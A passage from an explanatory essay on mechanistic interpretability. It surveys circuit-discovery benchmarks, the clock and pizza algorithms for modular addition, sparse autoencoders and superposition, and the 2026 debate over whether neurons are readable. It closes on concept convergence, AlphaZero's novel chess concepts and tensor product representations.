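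The last row is surprising because measuring each connection's effect exactly gave the best match to GPT-2's behaviour but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because the method is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together. The second and third rows also show that two methods with similar scores on the known circuit can differ greatly in how well they reproduce GPT-2's behaviour. The two tests use different networks, and a single small model is weak evidence for ranking methods. Still, the table gives reason to doubt that a high faithfulness score means a method has found the true circuit.

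In a competition based on this benchmark later in 2025, entrants improved some scores on ordinary models, for example by averaging the results of several methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). On multiple-choice questions, the lowest mismatch for a small Qwen model fell from 0.05 to 0.04. None of the new entries has a score on the known circuit, so 0.81 is still the best result there.

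### Adding on a clock

The algorithm in a compiled network is known because somebody wrote the program first. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, instead trained small transformers and then worked out the algorithm from the weights and activations. The task was modular addition, in which numbers wrapped around at 113, much as hours wrap around on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2.

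The network first places each number on a circle and stores the cosine and sine of its angle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, or (−1, 0). It then combines the two using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

Here these give 0.5 and 0.87, the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c as cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

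The wrong answer 3 o'clock scores 0.87, not much less than the right answer's 1. With 113 numbers instead of 12, the nearest wrong answers score more than 0.998. The network therefore adds up scores from several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. Suppose a second circle moves 150° for each hour. The right answer scores 1 there too, but 3 o'clock scores −0.87, which brings the total for 3 o'clock to 0. The right answer's total is 2, and no wrong answer's total is more than 1.

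Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation that corresponded to particular speeds. They also used it to explain grokking, in which these networks first memorize their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, get new sums right. They measured the circular components directly and found that these had grown gradually before this improvement, and that the network then got rid of its memorized answers. This is good evidence for the account, because it was built to explain the networks' answers but also helps explain how they learned.

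However, other networks solve the same task differently. *The Clock and the Pizza*, published the same year, calls the method above the clock algorithm and reports that very similar networks often use another, the pizza algorithm. It also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and the midpoint between 1 and 1 is at 1 o'clock, directly opposite. On a clock, both pairs add up to 2, and every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. The network can therefore find the answer from which line the midpoint is on, and these lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. When the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is so close to the centre that the line is hard to identify, and the network has to rely on its other circles.

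According to *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention change. Some run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once. So a researcher who had worked out how one network operates could be wrong about another that has nearly the same design and gives the same answers.

How different the two algorithms are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that a number from 0 to 11 must be 11 if it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In a pizza network for addition that wraps around at 59, one group of neurons responds to numbers spaced about 4 apart, which narrows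 down the answer much as a remainder would. Groups with other spacings narrow it further. The same pattern appears in a clock network. This is again the problem of choosing between explanations, but here researchers know both networks well enough to say exactly what they share and where they differ.

Neither algorithm resembles the way people describe adding. Someone explaining 8 + 6 on a clock would probably say that it makes 14 and that 14 minus 12 is 2, but neither network computes 14 at any step.

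Those networks only do modular addition. A language model trained on millions of pages of human arithmetic might add more like people do, and Mueller and colleagues tested this with ordinary two-digit sums. At school, people learn to work out 17 + 25 by adding 7 and 5, writing 2 and carrying the 1. If a model does this, swapping in the "carry" from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change its answer from 42 to 32. With the best alignment, swaps produced the predicted answer in 65% of tests on Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, and in 44% on the smaller Gemma 2. The researchers describe the first result as only faint signs of success and the second as no better than chance.

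These models may not carry at all, or they may store the carry in a form that linear methods miss. In the later competition, a new method again reached only 65% on Llama. More flexible methods found other variables more reliably; the best score for a city's continent, for example, rose from 83% to 89%. But Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods can find variables that the model does not contain, as the theorem about unrestricted maps implies.

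### Looking for concepts in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a method gives the same results on it as on a trained network, those results cannot be evidence of learned concepts.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few features from a long list. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, and with versions in which random numbers replaced either all the weights or all except the vectors that represent tokens. As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that even two uses of the same word got unrelated vectors.

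They then picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder and had a language model describe what each responded to. To score a description, they showed the language model passages with certain tokens highlighted and asked it to judge from the description whether the highlighting was correct. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Only the control with random input vectors scored close to chance.

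That last result may arise because a random network still starts with the same vector every time it reads "spider", and its layers scramble this vector in a consistent way. A feature can therefore respond only to the word "spider", and "the word *spider*" would describe it accurately. The network would still not encode the fact that spiders have eight legs. Heap and colleagues say this could be regarded as a simple computation that the autoencoder interprets correctly, so even a random network may contain a little to find.

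Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features stand for more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. A wide spread is not enough to show learning, because it also appeared in the control with random input vectors, where the descriptions were nearly useless. A feature with both a wide spread and an accurate description is better evidence of learning than one with only an accurate description.

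Earlier studies had found larger differences between trained and random networks. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that description scores could be used to distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues found something similar in their smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A 2024 study of chess-playing transformers by Adam Karvonen and colleagues also found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues think that language may be a special case because individual words already correspond to rare and meaningful concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork may not be rare. They argue that a high average score does not show that sparse autoencoders have learned something from trained models, though they do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from them.

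### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the fish's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 false positives.

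*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one. It tests a BERT model with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with some success. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but it would not explain the probe's success. A random network still preserves information about which words are in its input, and words like "awful" predict a bad review. The probe can therefore succeed even though the network does not compute sentiment.

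The proposed remedy is to run the same method on copies of the network with random weights and check whether the trained network's result is clearly different. For probes, this test eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects look much smaller. Researchers can answer other questions by randomizing a single block of the network or using a snapshot from partway through training. For instance, if a probe does just as well when only the token vectors come from the trained model, the later layers have added nothing that the probe can detect.

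*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that beating random networks is a weak test, because several different explanations can all pass it easily. Yavuz's separate groups of neurons for "France", for example, all did better than random neurons. When several parts of a network can each produce the same effect, researchers need more targeted interventions to learn how the parts work together. The paper also recommends judging explanations by how well they support prediction and control, instead of expecting to find the one true algorithm.

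### From small networks to large ones

Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in their small models will not give faithful results in a state-of-the-art one. That seems too strong. The simple gradient method did badly on their models, perhaps because of how the models were trained, yet it can find circuits that closely reproduce GPT-2's behaviour. Failure on a benchmark is a good reason to doubt a method, but one has to check whether the benchmark itself caused the failure.

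Success on such tests is even harder to extend to large models, where each task seems to be spread across many more components. In InterpBench's model for the task with two names, swapping the activations of the median circuit component changed the answer 99% of the time, and swapping those outside the circuit had almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement on GPT-2 small, using the circuit earlier researchers found by hand. The median component changed the answer 1.4% of the time inside the circuit and 0.8% of the time outside it. A method that easily separates 99% from zero may fail to separate 1.4% from 0.8%. The benchmark's models also have too few features for superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders.

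The work on modular addition shows that people can sometimes describe a trained network's algorithm exactly, even when nobody designed it. But the conditions were unusually good, because the network performed only one task and there were only 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113). The researchers also had to recognize that the network was using trigonometry. Someone who looked only for steps that people report, such as the 14 in 8 + 6, would have found nothing and might have concluded that the network had memorized its answers.

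## Inspecting the parts: how many neurons and features mean something to people

Researchers who draw a language model's reasoning as a graph have to decide what the nodes stand for. Neurons are the obvious choice, since the network already computes with them, but they have proved hard to label. In the first large attempt, in 2023, OpenAI had one language model write descriptions of the roughly 307,000 neurons in another, GPT-2 XL. Only 5,203 of them, about 1.7%, got a good explanation, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

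Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem unrelated. In a well-known example from 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier from Google, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A graph node for this neuron would need the label "cat or car", and a reader could not tell which of the two the network had found in a particular picture.

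### Storing more concepts than there are neurons

The superposition hypothesis is that such neurons arise because a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons. Any one text involves only a few of those concepts, so their directions can overlap without much interference.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It can space the three directions evenly, 120° apart:

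- spider: (1, 0)
- ant: (−0.5, 0.87)
- web: (−0.5, −0.87)

Five units of spider alone give the vector (5, 0). The reading for spider is 5, and the readings for ant and web are both −2.5. If the next step sets negative readings to zero, only spider remains and the overlap does no harm. With five units each of spider and ant, both readings come out at about 2.5, half of what they should be. With five units of all three, the contributions cancel and the vector is (0, 0). The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts seldom occur together. Neither neuron has a meaning of its own, because the first takes part in all three concepts and the second in two. Real layers have thousands of numbers, enough for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so each pair interferes much less than in this example.

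A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, the simplest being that the concepts' directions do not line up with the neurons. The earlier directions for spider, (0.6, 0.8), and ant, (0.8, −0.6), are at right angles, so two numbers can represent both concepts without overlap, even though each number depends on both.

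### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If concepts are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of them, often many times longer than the list of neurons. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed starting vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active, which is never negative. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that calculate the strengths, to minimize

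squared error of the sum + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term, the sparsity penalty, makes the autoencoder use few features at a time, on the theory that the original network also uses few concepts at a time. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ. With a larger λ, the autoencoder uses fewer features but reproduces the network's activity less accurately. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, such as 50.

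The features start without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and have a person or a language model describe what the passages share. When Anthropic tried this on a one-layer language model in 2023, its rater gave the median feature a score of 12 out of 14 and the median neuron a score of 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron. Because of results like these, much of the field switched from neurons to features, and most attribution graphs use features as their nodes.

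But the training objective rewards short descriptions, which need not be the true ones. The first section's example vector, (3.8, 3.4), was made of five units of spider and one of ant. Suppose that the autoencoder has learned those two directions, as well as "web" at (1, 0). The true description has no error, and its strengths add up to 6. But 4.25 units of spider and 1.25 units of web also give exactly (3.8, 3.4):

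4.25 × 0.6 + 1.25 = 3.8

4.25 × 0.8 = 3.4

These strengths add up to only 5.5, so "spider and web" scores better on the objective than "spider and ant" for any positive λ. In a real autoencoder, training also adjusts the directions, which gives it more ways to find a description that has a low total strength but differs from what the network did.

### Unstable, split and missing features

If a sparse autoencoder found the network's own list of concepts, training it twice should give the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between training runs. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders that used the penalty above were more stable than those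 that kept a fixed number of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Two researchers graphing the same run of the model with separately trained autoencoders could therefore have mostly different nodes to choose from, and they might also disagree about the edges.

Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) compares the length of the list to a knob that sets the resolution, with a short list giving a coarse view that is easier to understand and a long one bringing out finer distinctions. One "spider" feature in a short list might become separate features for living spiders, toy spiders and Spider-Man in a longer one. People also use categories of different sizes, so splitting does not make the features wrong, but the number of steps in a graph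 does depend partly on the list length the researcher picked.

Absorption is a more serious problem, because a feature that looks reliable can fail to activate on some words that fit its label. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues describe a feature that was active on words starting with S but not on "short". A more specific feature for "short" represented the first letter instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If "short" and "starts with S" are two directions at right angles, each at strength 1, the penalty for using both features is 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them can represent the pair at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. Anyone who relied on the label "starts with S" would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the first letter of "short".

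Features also fail to reproduce part of each activation. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated how much this matters by inserting the best autoencoders of the time at one layer of a language model, so that later layers received the reconstructed activations instead of the originals. The model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a chain of features requires autoencoders at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq adds that the problem tends to look smaller in papers because they report the rise in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is a much bigger setback than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take by far the most training.

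### The case that neurons were readable all along

This work would be unnecessary if the neurons were already readable. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly are, and that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence that convinced the field otherwise. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Cammarata revisits the network that started the dispute. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, the car-and-cat neuron was responding to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share. In another famous case, a car detector's output seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, apparently storing information about the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

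He blames InceptionV1's least readable neurons on a flawed design and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense to the original researchers. After he changed the design, without changing the model's size or training data, he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. If superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, the small versions should have packed unrelated concepts together. Instead, a small version would have one neuron for cars in general, while larger versions would have separate neurons for different cars. This size comparison is the best evidence in the essay because the two accounts predict different results. But it is about an image classifier, and "easy to interpret" is a judgement about what the neurons respond to, which doesn't show that later layers use a neuron the way its label suggests.

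For language models, Cammarata's figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open model. He counts neuron "poles" instead of neurons. In the simplest networks, a neuron's activation is never negative, but in many current models it is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is a pole, and the two can have different meanings. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained.

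The offshoots come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron begins responding to cases similar to those it first detected, and then to cases similar to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take this for an arbitrary mixture, but someone who followed it through training would see how each step led to the next.

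Superposition and recursive generalization therefore differ on which things should share a neuron. Under superposition, a neuron's meanings can be unrelated, as long as they rarely interfere with each other. Under recursive generalization, a chain of similar cases should connect them. This difference can be tested, but an ingenious person can connect almost any two things, so the test needs a record of training or a comparison with random pairs. Even when such a chain explains how a neuron got its meanings, it doesn't provide a useful label. If the "iy" neuron is active in the middle of a sentence, the label "iy, or things related to DIY" doesn't tell a reader which one the network has detected.

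### What counts as one job

Cammarata says the 90% depends on several choices. One is how weak an activation can be and still count. He describes a neuron that is strongly active for the Titanic and weakly active for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. This neuron has a single meaning only if the weak activations are ignored; otherwise it has a family of related meanings. When he looked more closely at some smaller samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He also mentions the depth of the layer, and whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing or two. Tools can also make related activations look unrelated. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations came just before the word "boat", and the software missed the connection because it analyzed only the preceding text.

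Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they hardly affect the output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks (experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

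That is good evidence that the strong activations matter most in this model, but Bushnaq's warning about loss applies here too, because 2.9% could represent a lot of lost training. The result may also not hold for other kinds of network. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* examined the same question in image classifiers and found that a neuron's highest activations accounted for only a small part of its effect on the output. Weaker activations often came from quite different images. A label based on the strongest examples would then describe only a small part of what the neuron does.

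Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's strong activations and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

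The researchers then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. A language model given the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a random passage will rarely have anything to do with, say, Colorado, and a passage about Utah would be harder to tell apart. In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the recoverable performance. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. These tests are much stricter than checking whether a label looks right, because a vague or merely suggestive description would be of little help in either of the last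 two.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Other researchers had been finding useful neurons without relying on Cammarata's argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. This removes one practical reason for preferring features, namely that graphs of neurons would be far too big to read.

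In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. Both are at Anthropic, where Shone did the work as part of a fellowship program. Each neuron has one fixed output vector, w, and whenever it is active it adds

activation × w

A neuron can be active on many kinds of text and still add the same thing each time. One neuron in Llama 3.1 helps the model name John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and also John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Going by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, and an automated description of those inputs didn't mention "John". Going by its output, it promotes the word "John". (It does so through its negative pole, adding −w.)

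Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure is not comparable with Cammarata's, because it counts occasions on which a neuron contributes something, while his counts poles. It also uses a different standard. The word "John" can refer to several concepts, so a node labelled "John" would not show whether the model was representing an apostle or a hacking tool. Similarly, in the spider question, a neuron that promotes "eight" might do so for spiders, octopuses and rowing crews, so its output would be clear but would not show whether the model had identified a spider.

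Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is evidence against the worry that each layer represents concepts in its own way, which would make it hard to compare neurons in different layers. They agree that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but they found that the neurons involved generally represent things related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they go on to use neurons to detect harmful text and to steer and audit models.

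### Where the disagreement remains

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer.

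inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity result from one model holds for others. The study covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each has to keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-network models, from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3.

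The reply also questions the 7.8% figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. They had left alone one expert that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai counts that expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a better ranking of the neurons lowers this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. These results don't contradict the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested, but they do mean that a model can be hard to read even when its neurons are readable. A complete graph of one token's computation in the largest Gemma 3 would have hundreds of thousands of nodes, though a graph of one narrow behaviour might need only about 100, as Arora and colleagues found for verbs.

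The choice of test texts could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability most for unexpected behaviour, so labels should be tested on unusual texts, such as gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. If the Titanic neuron's label holds only for ordinary web pages, it will be least reliable for the unexpected behaviour that investigators most need to explain.

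Evidence from older image networks conflicts with Cammarata's. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares the neurons of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components explained the network more completely and were easier to interpret. Cammarata might reply that AlexNet's design has problems like InceptionV1's, but nobody seems to have checked.

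The two sides may partly be describing different places in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of each layer. The residual stream has to carry everything that later layers might need, so it needs compression more. Linsefors argues that if the neurons overlapped as well, the interference would build up too much, and correcting it would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. A small test network seemed to show neurons computing in superposition, because it calculated 100 functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces its advantage to noise that mixed the inputs together. The advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

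If Linsefors is right, neurons could serve as nodes for the steps of a computation, but researchers would still need sparse autoencoders or similar tools to read the vectors that pass between layers. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the evidence. Cammarata's 90% is a rough estimate by one group, using thresholds that other researchers have not yet tried.

### Whether models and people arrive at the same concepts

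A label can fit only if the network has a concept that people also have. Separately trained networks often end up with similar representations, which is some reason to expect them to share concepts with people too. Anthropic's 2023 study found that most features were shared between different models. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis goes further and proposes that networks converge on a single representation of reality.

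Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, tested whether one language model can *use* another's representations. They might give one model the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin". They then take another model's activations at the word "France", convert them and substitute them for the first model's activations at "Germany". If the answer changes to "Paris", the representation has transferred.

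The conversion is deliberately simple:

new vector = average of model B + s × R × (vector from model A − average of model A)

R is a rotation or reflection, and s is a single number that adjusts for overall size. R keeps all the angles between vectors, so it can line up France and Germany in the two models only if both already arrange their countries in nearly the same pattern. The researchers fitted R on fewer than 5,000 facts and tested it on subjects not used in the fitting.

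Across 20 pairs of models, the answer changed as intended in a median of 41% of tests. With the receiving model's own "France" vector, the median was only 55%, so the converted vectors did about three-quarters as well. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%. More flexible conversions rarely helped, which is reassuring because flexible maps can easily fit almost anything. Chaining two rotations, from one model to a second and then to a third, worked almost as well as a direct rotation.

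So the models share a good deal of structure, at least for simple facts such as capitals and authors. But a rotation mixes all the coordinates, so two models can arrange countries the same way even if none of their coordinates match. The result also doesn't show that people would recognize the directions along which the countries are arranged.

Changde Du and colleagues (2025) compared models with people more directly in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They asked models to pick the odd one out of three objects, a task that psychologists had already given to people. From 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects, they worked out 66 dimensions that predict the models' answers. Many of the dimensions were easy to name, and they resembled those behind human choices.

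Both studies used models trained on human writing, in which people have already sorted the world into countries, capitals, animals and tools. The similar concepts may therefore come from this shared source rather than from any general tendency of minds to converge. A better test would use a system that had not been trained on anything expressing human ideas.

### Chess concepts that people did not have

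AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is close to such a system. It learned chess from the rules by playing against itself, without any human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that simple probes could still detect many human chess concepts in its activations, including some about material and king safety. So some convergence happens without human examples, though AlphaZero and people play the same game and so face the same problems.

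Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers recorded the network's activations along the line of play it preferred and along a worse line that it had considered. They then searched for a direction v that satisfied

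v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on the worse line)

for the positions they were studying, while keeping the entries of v small in total, much as a sparse autoencoder does with its strengths. The result is a direction that captures something AlphaZero favours, without any human label as a starting point.

Many such directions could be useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which didn't yet know the concept, on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if the earlier version then chose moves more like the full AlphaZero's in new positions of the same kind. To check that a concept was new, they tested whether activation patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could, and kept it if so.

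They then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters. Each player first solved puzzles based on the concepts without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice with this style of puzzle might explain some of the improvement. The score also measured whether players found AlphaZero's move, which they could learn to do using a rule of thumb quite unlike the direction in AlphaZero's activations. The student network is better evidence that something could be learned from the example positions, because the researchers could test it on many more positions.

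The grandmasters learned these concepts from positions and moves because the concepts had no names. Chess players could eventually invent names for them, as they did for the fork and the pin. Until then, anyone who labels AlphaZero's internals with existing chess terms will either leave these concepts out or give them the names of similar concepts, and the second mistake would be harder to notice.

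## Replacing a network's vectors with symbol structures

A complete and accurate list of the concepts active in a network can still leave out what the network represents. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" involve the same three concepts, but a person who reports thinking one doesn't mean the other. Sentences, equations and computer code record this difference through the position of each symbol. If a network's vectors also encode symbols and their positions, researchers should be able to write both down, calculate a vector from them, and substitute it for the network's own vector without changing the output.

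### The argument that networks need symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that neural networks could explain thought only by implementing a symbol system. They started from what they called systematicity. Native English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", whereas someone who learned English from a phrase book might know only one of the sentences. They said the same about thoughts, and explained this by proposing that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, consist of the same parts in different places.

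Some network researchers had suggested using a separate unit for each combination of a thing and its role, such as "John-subject" and "Mary-object". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such units are related only by the spelling of their labels. The unit "John-subject" has no more to do with "John-object" than with "has a handle", so the scheme doesn't explain why anyone who can think of John as the subject can also think of him as the object. It also can't distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because both would activate the same units. Adding units such as "John as the one who loves Mary" would fix that, but the network would soon need about as many units as there are sentences.

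Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits run a program. In that case, they argued, the network would describe the hardware, and the theory of thinking would still be about symbols. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for anyone who hopes networks offer an alternative to the language of thought. A network must explain systematic thought to be adequate, but if it does so by implementing a language of thought, it isn't an alternative to one.

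Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the argument assumed network researchers did not use structured representations, when many had tried to build them. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, for example, introduced the tensor product representation in 1987.

### Binding words to places

Suppose a network uses the vector (2, 1) for cats and (1, 3) for dogs, and represents a sentence by adding the vectors of its words. If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are both represented as (3, 4). The binding problem is how a network can keep track of which word goes in which place in the sentence.

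Smolensky's solution gives a vector to each filler (an element of the structure, such as "cats") and another to each role (a place in the structure, such as "subject"). To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's. The result is a grid called a tensor product, written with the sign ⊗. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), then "cats chase dogs" gives these grids, with a bar between the rows:

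cats ⊗ subject = [2, 2 | 1, 1]

dogs ⊗ object = [1, −1 | 3, −3]

sum = [3, 1 | 4, −2]

"Dogs chase cats" gives [3, −1 | 4, 2], so the two sentences now differ. To find the subject of the first sentence, multiply each row of its grid by the subject role, add, and halve the result:

(3 × 1 + 1 × 1) ÷ 2 = 2

(4 × 1 + (−2) × 1) ÷ 2 = 1

This gives (2, 1), the vector for cats. The same steps with the object role give (1, 3), the vector for dogs. Exact recovery is possible as long as no role's vector is a combination of the others.

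A network's own vectors will rarely look like such a grid, even if they contain the same information. The full formula therefore allows for stretching, mixing and shifting:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here each f is the vector of a filler, each r is the vector of that filler's role, W is a table of weights that turns the grid into a vector of the right size, and b is a fixed vector. If W doubles every number and b adds 1 to each, "cats chase dogs" becomes (7, 3, 9, −3). None of the four numbers stands for cats or for the subject, but we can still recover both.

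This answers part of the 1988 argument. The vector for cats is the same whether cats are the subject or the object, so a system that can build one sentence has what it needs to build the other. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted symbols that literally contain their parts, as "John loves Mary" contains the word "Mary", and no part of (7, 3, 9, −3) is the word "cats". *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's proposal among several answers and says it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. His proposal also described how someone could design a network, and left open whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

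### Fitting the formula to a trained network

*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) used a method called DISCOVER to look for such structures in trained networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to large language models. Smolensky is one of its four authors, so this is a test of the theory by people who favour it.

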